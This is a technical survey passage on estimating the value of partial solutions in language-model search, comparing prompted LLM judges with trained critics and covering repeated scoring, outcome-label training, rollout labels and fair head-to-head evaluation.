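The clearest measurement inside a tree search comes from Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. Their agent carries out tasks on realistic copies of websites, and the search expands the most promising page first. To score a state, GPT-4o received the task, screenshots of the pages so far and the actions taken. It reasoned in writing and then gave one of three verdicts: success (worth 1), failure but on the way to success (0.5), or failure (0). The program averaged 20 such verdicts, sampled at a temperature of 1. On 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the scorer:

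| Scorer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1 scoring | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, 5 scorings | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 scorings | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success signal | 43.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so the size of each step is uncertain. Still, the rise of 8.5 points between one scoring and twenty is large compared with what the variance formula predicts for a correlated estimator. The verdict scale may partly explain the rise. One scoring allows only three different scores, so many states tie, whereas twenty allow 41. The search also stops as soon as a state's score passes a threshold, so with one scoring, a single mistaken "success" is enough to stop it.

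Repeated scoring didn't make up for a weaker model. With LLaVA-v1.6-34B as the scorer, twenty scorings gave 30.0%, close to what a single scoring by GPT-4o gave. LLaVA saw only the current page, which may explain some of the gap.

The number of candidates also matters, because the highest of many noisy scores is often high by chance. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. On one competition problem, only one of the 200 solutions was right. The model approved it in 98% of checks and the best-scoring wrong answer in 76%. At those rates, the wrong answer would tie with or beat the right one in 76% of trials with one check each, 11% with ten, and well under 1% with fifty. The full procedure cost about $650 for one such problem at the prices of the time.

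In that example, repeated checks worked because the model approved the right solution more often than the wrong ones. When a model is wrong more often than right on an item, a majority vote is less accurate than a single vote. If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested this on cases that had caused trouble in their search. GPT-4o picked the correct solution from a pair 43.2% of the time with one vote and 35.4% with five. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, improved from 84.5% with one vote to 92% with five.

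Repeated checks improve even a trained verifier's accuracy only up to a point. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning to check finished solutions to competition problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 94.5% with two checks per solution to about 97.5% with 64. They attribute the remaining errors to the model's bias, which further checks can't remove.

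### Getting more out of each reply

Part of what repeats achieve is simply to break ties, and a program can do that in one call by reading the probabilities of the possible scores. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how this compares with repetition. Their verifier is a prompted estimator for agents' runs, meaning the full record of an agent's actions on a task. The prompt presents the task, two runs and one criterion, and asks for a score for each run on a 20-step scale. The score of a run τ on a task x is

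R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g).

The innermost sum runs over the G score tokens and gives the expected score, the same probability-weighted average that works for a simple rating scale. φ(v_g) is the number that token v_g stands for. The outer sums average this score over K repeats and C criteria.

Ordinary scoring keeps only the most probable score, so it often produces ties. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ordinary scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash tied in 27% of comparisons between two runs. Averaging 16 repeats reduced this to 5.5%, whereas expected scores produced no ties even without repeats. In one pair of runs that Kwok and colleagues scored 100 times, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct run 12 times and tied the other 88. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have made it right only 56 times on average. The expected score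 on the same scale preferred the correct run 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With a 20-point scale, it preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

Kwok and colleagues then varied each part of the formula and measured how often the verifier scored a successful run above a failed run on the same task. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
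|---|---|---|
| Score tokens: 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeats: 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Criteria: any one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure.

These gains are small, and the number of calls they require varies greatly. Reading twenty probabilities instead of one requires no extra calls. Scoring on three criteria triples the calls and adds two or three points. Repeating the scoring sixteen times takes sixteen times as many calls and adds 2.7 points, or 27 more correct choices in a thousand comparisons. The gains also overlap, since a single expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ones.

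The variance formula helps to explain why the repeats improved accuracy so little. If the gaps between the two runs' scores are roughly normal, a rise from 74.7% to 77.4% implies that about 77% of the variance in a single gap persists from one repeat to the next, which is well within the range of correlations measured on VerifyBench. More repeats would then raise accuracy to just under 78% at most. Repeats helped more when Qwen 3.6 35B compared videos of robots. Its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.4% with eight repeats, then levelled off.

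Using a better model raised accuracy more than repeating the scoring did. Kwok and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from GPT-5.5, so they passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used that model's probabilities instead. One pass of this pair was right 80.1% of the time. GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores were right 74.9% of the time when it scored once and 79.1% when sixteen scores were averaged.

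The verifier used eight repeats for each of three criteria, or 24 calls per pair, to choose among five GPT-5.5 runs on each Terminal-Bench task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, about three tasks out of 89. Perfect selection would have raised it to 92.1%.

Most of these figures concern finished runs. Kwok and colleagues also used the verifier to choose among candidate actions at each step, which is closer to scoring partial solutions. Increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another agent benchmark, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. But the scores of unfinished runs may not measure value. They rose steadily in successful runs (a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number) and nearly as steadily in failed ones (0.77). A true value would fall on average over failed runs, because it has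 to end at zero. Kwok and colleagues describe the score as a measure of progress, and a run can progress towards a wrong result.

The need for repeated samples depends on whether the model reasons before it scores. If it outputs only the score, the token probabilities from one call give the distribution that repeated sampling would estimate. If it reasons first, those probabilities depend on the reasoning it generated, and repeated sampling averages over different lines of reasoning. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't replace this averaging, because the score then rests on a single line of reasoning, which may be a poor one.

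### How many labelled examples

Examples in the prompt can reduce or increase b and a(s), the parts of the error that repeated sampling can't reduce. *Many-shot* prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of examples, became practical once models could accept long inputs.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried putting up to 128 examples in the prompt in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* GPT-4o graded solutions to grade-school word problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it graded the same solutions again. Its ratings became more consistent with more examples. Extra examples without ratings made almost no difference.

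However, GPT-4o itself had assigned the ratings in those examples, without being shown any examples. The ratings could therefore teach the model to repeat its usual grades but not to correct them. In the variance formula, eᵢ shrinks and ρ rises. Song and colleagues found that the written evaluations improved, but they also used GPT-4o to judge that improvement.

When people supplied the labels, most of the benefit came from the first few examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which introduces a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, varies the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. Going beyond three to five examples usually changed the result little, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) found no significant improvement from adding one agreed example for each label.

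Examples can also help on one kind of item and harm on another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a basic prompt with two that contain examples, one short and one long:

| Prompt | All items | Items with near agreement | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 98.1% | 61.8% |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 97.7% | 65.0% |
| Long, with examples | 96.0% | 93.6% | 66.3% |

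The long prompt made the judges less lenient, which helped on ambiguous items but did more harm than good on the others. In a search, such a shift affects how many states fall below a pruning threshold, even if their ranking hardly changes.

The mix of labels matters as well as their number. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judged answers to questions about videos after seeing four examples, of which one, two or three were marked "yes". A majority of "yes" examples made the model accept more answers, but a majority of "no" examples didn't make it accept fewer. A developer who collects examples mainly from successful solutions therefore risks a scorer that is too generous.

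None of these experiments used partial solutions with outcome labels, which a developer would get by running the policy on training problems. These labels are noisy because each records only one attempt. If four examples all come from states with value 0.7, there is a 76% chance that at least one is labeled "failed", and the model may then infer a fault in a good state. Labels such as "6 of 8 attempts succeeded" give more information in the same space. To choose how many examples to include, a developer can try 0, 4, 16 and 64 on a separate set of states with known values, keeping the mix of outcomes the same, and compare the rankings and the bias.

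### When to stop

Scores can look stable even when the choice based on them changes from run to run. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model scored eight attempts at reading each of 39 tables, and scored every attempt three times. All three scores were identical for 69% of the attempts, but the set of top-scoring attempts was the same all three times for only 41% of the tables. When candidates are close, a small change in one score can change the winner, so it is more important to check that the ranking is stable than that the scores are.

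Most comparisons need only a few votes to settle, but a few remain uncertain even after many. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. It took eleven votes to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. Three would have been enough if every pair had been equally uncertain, but some pairs were close to an even split. Many others were almost unanimous, so giving every pair eleven votes would waste most of them.

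*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more scorings to the items whose scores vary most. Suppose one state's scores have a variance of 0.01 and another's have a variance of 0.09. Splitting twenty scorings equally gives standard errors of 0.03 and 0.09, while giving two to the first state and eighteen to the second makes both standard errors 0.07. In a search, the extra scorings help only if the state's score is also near the cut-off for keeping it.

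With a beam that keeps five states, one can therefore score every state three times, rank them, and then rescore only the states whose averages lie close to the boundary between fifth and sixth place. Each round scores those states a few more times and updates the ranking, and the process stops when two rounds in a row leave the same five states in the beam. Zhao and colleagues staged their checks similarly. They checked each solution ten times, discarded those with an average below 0.2, and used the remaining forty checks on the rest.

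The pilot gives an upper limit on the number of scorings, k. Once k reaches 10(1 − ρ)/ρ, the variance of the mean is within 10% of its floor, so more scorings would reduce it only slightly. This takes ten scorings at ρ = 0.5, three at ρ = 0.77 and two at ρ = 0.9.

If two states still swap ranks at that limit, their average scores are nearly equal, and the errors that repeated scoring can't remove are probably larger than the gap between them. The search can keep both states, or the model can compare them directly. Zhao and colleagues' search solved 457 of 500 competition problems using averaged scores alone, and would have solved 460 by taking the most common answer. When the model also compared the closest candidates directly, the search solved 467.

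## Training a critic on outcome labels

Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove the errors a prompted estimator makes consistently. A developer with a set of problems whose answers are known can instead train a critic on whether earlier attempts got them right. The standard recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and trained critics, which they called verifiers, to pick the best of many solutions to each problem.

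### The procedure

1. Choose the policy and stop changing it. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for only two passes over the training problems, because its solutions became too similar after that.
2. Set some problems aside for checking. The split has to be by problem, since a critic that has seen other solutions to a problem may have memorised the answer.
3. Sample many solutions to each remaining problem. Cobbe and colleagues took 100 per problem at a temperature of 0.7, or about 750,000 in all.
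4. Have a program compare each final answer with the known one and record a 1 or a 0.
5. Give every state in the solution a target, usually the solution's final mark.
6. Add an output to a language model that produces one number per state, and fit the model so that these numbers come close to the targets.
7. Compare the critic's scores with rollouts from states in the problems set aside.

Turning a policy into a critic can require as few as two new parameters. Cobbe and colleagues copied the policy, reserved one vocabulary token for the critic's output, and added two learned numbers that scale and shift the model's raw score for that token. They also kept training the critic to predict the text of solutions, which improved its scoring of them.

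Training usually minimises squared error or cross-entropy. For a prediction v and a label y, the squared error is (v − y)². The cross-entropy loss is −ln v if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − v) if the label is 0. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily. When a solution fails, the loss for a prediction of 0.99 is 1.5 times the loss for 0.8 under squared error and 2.9 times under cross-entropy. Cobbe and colleagues tried both and found a negligible difference.

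### Targets for a four-step solution

In one GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim collected 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sold all but 24 gallons at $3.50 a gallon, and the question is how much she earned. The solution takes four steps: 68 − 18 = 50, 68 + 82 + 50 = 200, 200 − 24 = 176, and 176 × 3.50 = 616. The answer is right, so the final mark is 1. Suppose a half-trained critic gives the four unfinished states the scores in the second column.

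| State | Current score | Monte Carlo target | Temporal-difference target | Equal mixture (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After 50 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After 200 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After 176 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *Monte Carlo target* for every state is the solution's final mark. The *temporal-difference target* is the critic's current score for the next state, except before the last step, where it is the final mark. Although the solution succeeded, the temporal-difference target after the first step pulls the score down from 0.6 to 0.3 because the critic underrates the next state. Later training will correct the 0.3, but the correction moves back only one state at a time. Monte Carlo targets aren't affected by the critic's errors, but each one depends on the luck of one attempt. Temporal-difference targets vary less because a reasonably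 trained critic's scores already reflect many attempts.

Developers can mix the two with a number λ between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the end, the target for state t is

G_t = (1 − λ) V(s_{t+1}) + λ G_{t+1},

where V is the critic's current score and the last G is the final mark. Setting λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target and λ = 0 the temporal-difference target. Long solutions favour λ = 1 if every token counts as a step. With λ = 0.95, the final mark has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the target for a state 100 tokens earlier. VC-PPO, a reinforcement-learning method for long solutions, therefore trains its critic with λ = 1 and uses 0.95 only to work out credit for the policy. *VAPO* (2025), a later method, also uses separate settings for the two.

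### Why copied marks converge on the value

When a single solution's outcome label is copied to each of its steps, it is a poor estimate of the policy's chance of success from that step. If the policy succeeds from a state 80% of the time, the label is still either 1 or 0, so its root-mean-square error is 0.4. In the Mrs. Lim problem, a mistake in the last multiplication would also give three correct steps a label of 0.

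Over many solutions the errors cancel. Suppose 50 sampled solutions begin with 68 − 18 = 50 and 40 of them end correctly. The critic must give that state one score v, and the squared error over the 50 marks is smallest where its derivative is zero:

2 Σ (v − yᵢ) = 0, so v = Σ yᵢ / 50 = 0.8.

Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. Yu and colleagues give this argument for any state, and it explains how a critic can learn the value of unfinished solutions from labels on finished ones.

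The argument depends on the same state occurring many times. In free text, most states beyond the first step or two occur only once, so the critic has to pool similar states, and the accuracy of its scores depends on how well it identifies them. There is also less evidence than the number of labels suggests, because all the steps of a solution share one mark. The GSM8K solutions that Yu and colleagues sampled contain about 3.4 million steps but have only 747,300 marks, from 7,473 problems.

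Cobbe and colleagues tested whether labelling every state helps. A critic trained to predict the outcome label after each token learned more slowly at first than one trained to predict it only at the end of a solution, but it ended up better and overfitted less. They suggest that predicting the label throughout encourages a model to judge the reasoning rather than just memorise the right answer. With such a critic choosing among 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter policy slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy that answered once.

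Yu and colleagues then used the scores to guide a search. For the Game of 24, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 900 games, sampled 100 solutions to each and trained a critic on the 90,000 labeled solutions. The fine-tuned model alone solved 11% of the test games. Beam search with the critic solved 78.7% with 20 candidates per level and 98.3% with 100. Both beam search results are the best over several beam widths, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. At the other widths, the search with 20 candidates solved 72.3% to 78.0%.

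They also trained the same model on the same solutions with labels for whether each step was correct. For the Game of 24, these labels agreed only 56.9% of the time with labels that also required the step to lie on a winning path. When the search kept one of 100 candidates at each level, the critic trained on outcome labels solved 84.3% of the games, and the critic trained on step correctness solved 4.7%. On GSM8K, the two kinds of step label agreed 98.6% of the time, and the two critics' best results with 100 candidates were close, at 73.8% and 72.2%. Training on outcomes instead of step correctness therefore matters most for problems in which a correct step can lead to a dead end.

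### Labels from rollouts, judges and people

Copying marks gives each state the result of the one attempt that passed through it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) instead ran eight rollouts from every step and counted the step as good if any of them reached the right answer. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The GSM8K part alone took about six million rollouts, assuming 4.5 steps per solution, the average in Yu and colleagues' samples.

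Rollout labels helped on hard problems. A critic trained on them picked a correct answer from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model on 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for a critic trained on outcome labels and 39.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%.

Math-Shepherd also checked its automatic labels against hand labels for 160 steps. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the automatic labels were right, but more rollouts made them less accurate because a step was labelled correct if any rollout succeeded. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance that the step is labelled correct is 19% with four rollouts and 56% with sixteen. Labels that recorded the share of successful rollouts came closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, but critics trained on either kind of label did about equally well.

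In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared labels from rollouts with labels from a prompted judge and with PRM800K, a set of solutions whose steps people had marked. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, checked each step of the same 860,000 solutions that were labelled by rollouts. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on each source of labels. They tested these models on choosing the best of eight solutions across seven mathematics benchmarks, and on finding the first wrong step in the solutions in ProcessBench.

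| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors on ProcessBench, with less than a third of the data. But ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, while rollouts estimate value, so the result doesn't show that rollouts are a poor source of value labels. In the best-of-eight test, the model trained on the team's own rollout labels scored highest, although no model beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

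That test probably understates the rollout-trained models too, because it multiplied the scores of all the steps. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that one step is correct, but a value already estimates whether the finished solution will be right. The four scores in Mrs. Lim's problem multiply to 0.07, even if the critic gives the finished solution a score of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked much better for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

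The human labels in PRM800K are for solutions written by GPT-4, according to Math-Shepherd. In its own test on MATH, critics trained on rollout labels beat those trained on PRM800K. The paper attributes this to having four times as much rollout data and to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models being scored.

Combining rollouts with a judge improved on rollouts alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on labels filtered this way, reached 67.6% in the best-of-eight test. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DuaShepherd, a model with separate outputs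 for step correctness and value, which performs better than using value alone.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, join a small number of step labels to a larger number of outcome labels. For each step, their model predicts a probability α that the step introduces an error into sound work and a probability β that it repairs an earlier error. The probability that the work is sound after step t is then

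p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t.

If p was 0.2, a step with α = 0.1 and β = 0.7 raises it to 0.74. Because the final p depends on every earlier step, a label on the final answer also trains the predictions at earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. In beam search, their model beat the Qwen team's by an average of 5.6%. Gan's model was smaller, with 4 billion parameters, but it was built on a newer base model, which may account for part of the gain.

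*Reasoning models* may write thousands of words before answering, and even how to divide such long solutions into steps is unclear. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kaiwen Wang, Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore cut each solution at four random points and ran one rollout from each. With 14 solutions per problem, that gave 56 marks for each problem. Models of four sizes wrote the solutions, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote all the rollouts, so the critic estimates the value for that model. Rollouts that ran out of space counted as failures. Wang and colleagues discarded the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 rollouts failed. This removed faulty problems but also states with values near zero, so the critic may overrate hopeless states.

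| Critic | Training problems | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 7,500 | 750,000 solutions |
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,473 | 747,300 solutions |
| Yu and colleagues, Game of 24 | 900 | 90,000 solutions |
| Math-Shepherd team | training sets of GSM8K and MATH | 440,000 solutions, eight rollouts per step |
| Wang and colleagues | 45,000 | 2.5 million rollouts |

These are the amounts of training data each group used, but smaller sets may be enough. With 10,000 training solutions, Math-Shepherd's critic was about four points more accurate than one trained on whether the final answer was correct.

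### Critics that fail against rollouts

Better search results don't prove that a critic's scores are accurate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) directly measured the accuracy of the critics that PPO trains alongside the policy. Using a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, they ran 256 rollouts from each intermediate state and treated the success rate as the true value. The critic's accuracy started low, and by the end of training 65% of its scores were within 0.05 of the true value. Estimates from a few fresh rollouts, nine by default, were that close for 70% to 90% of states. Most of the states must have been nearly certain successes or failures, because no success rate from nine rollouts is within 0.05 of 0.5.

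The critic was even worse at ranking steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Scoring the steps with fresh rollouts identified the best one with high accuracy, so the steps can't all have been equally good.

The critic's weakness did not show up in *explained variance*, a standard measure of quality. This is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's scores account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can reach that range by recognising which problems are easy. Suppose the states of an easy problem have values of 0.8 and 1.0, and those of a hard one have values of 0 and 0.2. A critic that scores every state of the easy problem 0.9 and every state of the hard one 0.1 explains 94% of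 the variance in value, but it can't rank two states of the same problem. Search needs that ranking, so a developer should measure it separately.

When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with nine rollouts per state, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, and a 1.1-billion-parameter policy did so in a third. But PPO's critics have a harder task than critics for a fixed policy. The critic they replaced was trained on a total of 64 solutions per problem, from a policy that kept changing, whereas Yu and colleagues' critic was trained on 100 from a single policy. The latter succeeded when the search kept only one state per level, which shows that a critic can rank steps well, at least in the Game of 24.

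The weakness has persisted in PPO. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compares how the critic's scores and the rollout values change from one state to the next. The rollout values often jump while the critic's scores barely move, a fault the paper calls value flattening. In a simple maze game with known values, the critic's scores became flatter as the maze grew.

### Repairs

Some of the trouble comes from how the critic is initialized. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), which introduced VC-PPO, examines critics that begin as copies of a reward model, which was trained for a different task. Their scores were biased by position, making early tokens seem to deserve more credit than late ones. The policy then learned to write ever shorter solutions, and its performance collapsed. The paper proposes training the critic on a fixed policy until its loss and explained variance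 settle, and only then training the policy. *VAPO* does the same. VinePPO's results suggest also testing how well the critic ranks partial solutions, since explained variance can look good even when the ranking is poor.

*S3AC* (2026) identifies two further obstacles. The initial policy produces few correct long solutions, so the critic has few of them to train on. The newly added output can also dominate the early updates to the rest of the model.

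A generative critic, which writes its assessment as text instead of producing a single number, may also help. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a conventional pretrained critic gained an early lead over policies trained without a critic, but finished only marginally ahead. Training with a generative critic led to better final results.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes a stronger case for trained critics. Its critic is frozen while the policy trains, and the critic's scores replace the answer checker's marks as the reward. When these scores were rounded to right or wrong, the policy did as well as one trained by PPO with the checker's marks. The critic's forecasts for partial solutions were also about as accurate as its scores for complete ones. The experiments cover only mathematics and one family of 4-billion-parameter models.

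Wang and colleagues' critic shows what a fixed policy and plenty of data can achieve in search. They tested it on 120 competition problems, with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a budget of 256 solutions:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the critic's scores | 43.2% |
| Search guided by the critic, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |
| The same search with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model | 40.2% |
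| The same search with Math-Shepherd's model | 41.6% |

More than half of the gain over majority voting came from scoring finished solutions. Accuracy fell when the search chose partial solutions at random and kept the weighted vote, so scoring partial solutions helped too. The search worked best when it scored the text once every 4,096 tokens. Scoring more often made it worse, possibly because the critic can't reliably detect the small changes in value over short stretches.

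### When the policy changes

Wang and colleagues also used their critic, which estimates value for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, to guide larger models. Search beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy. On one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that its solutions were too unlike those in the critic's training data. This policy also had half the budget, which may have reduced the gain.

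Further training of the policy can have the same effect. In Math-Shepherd, choosing solutions with the critic initially beat majority voting on MATH, 37.3% to 35.1%. After the policy was trained with that critic by reinforcement learning, majority voting scored 42.3% and the critic's choice scored 41.1%. On GSM8K, the critic kept a one-point lead.

An outdated critic does the most damage when the search prunes at a fixed threshold, because the search may keep discarding states from which the new policy would usually succeed. Before reusing a critic, a developer can run the new policy from a few hundred states and compare its success rates with the critic's scores. Rescaling the scores is enough if they are too low but in the right order, but if the order is wrong, the critic needs new training data.

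### Length, style and memorised answers

A critic learns whatever predicts the final mark in its training data, including features unrelated to sound reasoning. If most long solutions in the sample are wrong, the critic may learn to use length as a cue and reject a long solution that is going well. A developer can check for this by predicting the marks from length alone and comparing those predictions with the critic's on solutions to the same problem. If the critic is barely more accurate, it has learned little about the reasoning.

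Cobbe and colleagues found hints of such shortcuts. A small critic worked remarkably well on a much larger policy's solutions, which suggested to them that critics often rely on coarse cues. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the critic chose among up to 400 candidates, then fell as more were added. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution with the features the critic rewards.

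A critic trained on few problems can memorise their answers. Cobbe and colleagues suspect this is why their critics didn't help when trained on small datasets. Sampling more solutions to the same problems doesn't prevent this, because the answers stay the same. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced overfitting, most of all in critics that scored only finished solutions. To test for memorisation, a developer can change the numbers in a training problem and give the critic a correct solution to the new version. A critic that has memorised the old answer will tend to score the new solution too low.

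## Testing one against the other in the same search

Results from separate papers can't show whether a prompted estimator or a trained critic guides a search better. On the Game of 24, GPT-4 with the Tree of Thoughts prompt solved 74% of games, while Yu and colleagues' search with a trained critic solved up to 98.3%. But the two searches also used different policies and numbers of candidates, and either could account for the gap. A fair test runs both estimators in the same search and keeps everything else fixed.

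### Setting up the test

The policy has to be the same in both arms of the test, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy finishes it. A developer who expects to replace the policy later can repeat the test with the new one to see how much of the trained value function's advantage over the judge remains.

Both estimators also have to score the same candidates. Two searches that pick different first steps reach different states and may never have the same candidates to compare again. One remedy is to have the policy generate, say, twenty next steps the first time either search reaches a state, and to store that list for both searches to use. Another is to have both estimators score a fixed collection of states and their siblings, without any search. This compares the scores more cleanly, but only a live search shows how a bad score affects the outcome.

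The same search means the same algorithm and the same number of states kept, but not the same constants. A pruning threshold that suits a trained value function may discard nearly every state when a prompted judge scores them on a different scale. The developer should tune these constants separately for each estimator, using problems outside the test set and the same number of trials.

Equal compute is harder to arrange. A trained critic reads a state and outputs one number, while a prompted estimator may write hundreds of words first. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) expresses the cost of writing a step relative to the cost of scoring it with a trained model as

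λ = T × P_g / P_v,

where T is the length of the step in tokens and P_g and P_v are the sizes of the policy and the scorer. With 50-token steps and models of equal size, a score costs a fiftieth as much as the step. But the formula charges for only one token's worth of work per score and leaves out the work of reading the text, so a developer should measure running time as well.

A scorer that writes out its reasoning can use more compute than it took to write the solutions. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, counted the arithmetic operations for 32 long solutions to a competition problem. Writing the solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring them with a small trained model added 2%, whereas one written check of each solution by Heimdall, a trained verifier from Shi and Jin, added 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. That compute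 could have produced about 50 more solutions, so a fair test has to give the small model those extra solutions to score.

The test problems must be new to both estimators. That rules out the critic's training problems, the examples in the prompt, and any problems the developer used to choose the prompt's wording.

Three more arms make the result easier to interpret. The first chooses candidates at random, which shows what the search achieves with no information from a scorer. The second uses a scorer that knows the truth, where one exists, to show the most any estimator could achieve with these candidates. If the prompted estimator is a large model and the critic is a small one, the third prompts the critic's base model to separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

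A run without search belongs in the test too, because search can make results worse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a prompted judge guided a beam search by scoring partial responses from 0 to 100. Larger budgets improved the results in every setting, but for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions the search still did worse than writing the response directly.

### What each measure shows

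Suppose three sibling states have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two scorers rate them as follows.

| True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Scorer A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of attempts from states it scores 0.6 succeed, but it is useless for choosing among these siblings. Scorer B is badly calibrated and has a higher mean squared error (0.19 against 0.06), yet it always gives the best state the highest score. Scorer B is therefore the right one for a beam search. A search that prunes states scored below 0.25 needs good calibration as well as good ranking, because with scorer B it would discard the state whose value is 0.6.

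*Sibling ranking* is therefore the measure closest to what a beam search does. The developer takes pairs of siblings whose rollouts show clearly different values and counts how often the estimator ranks the better one first. Recording how much value the search loses by following the estimator's ranking also helps, because choosing a sibling worth 0.3 over one worth 0.9 is a much larger error than choosing 0.60 over 0.61.

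The developer checks *calibration* by grouping states by score and comparing each group's average score with its success rate. Calibration matters for pruning, deciding when to stop, and any search that mixes scores with actual outcomes.

*Error against rollouts* combines ranking and calibration in one number, but it includes the noise in the rollouts. With n rollouts and a success share V̂, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance is V̂(1 − V̂)/(n − 1). If the average squared gap between score and share is 0.05 and the noise variance averages 0.01, the estimator's own squared error is 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. The measure also somewhat favours the critic, because the critic was trained to predict the success rate of rollouts, whereas many judges are asked whether a correct solution is still reachable.

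*Final success*, the share of problems the search solves, is what the developer ultimately wants, but it is also the slowest and noisiest measure. When success rates are near 50%, a gap of five percentage points between two runs of 800 problems each is only about two standard errors. Final success also depends on the policy. If the policy rarely proposes a good step, two very different estimators can get the same result, although the other measures can still show the difference between them.

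### A trained critic against prompted GPT-3.5

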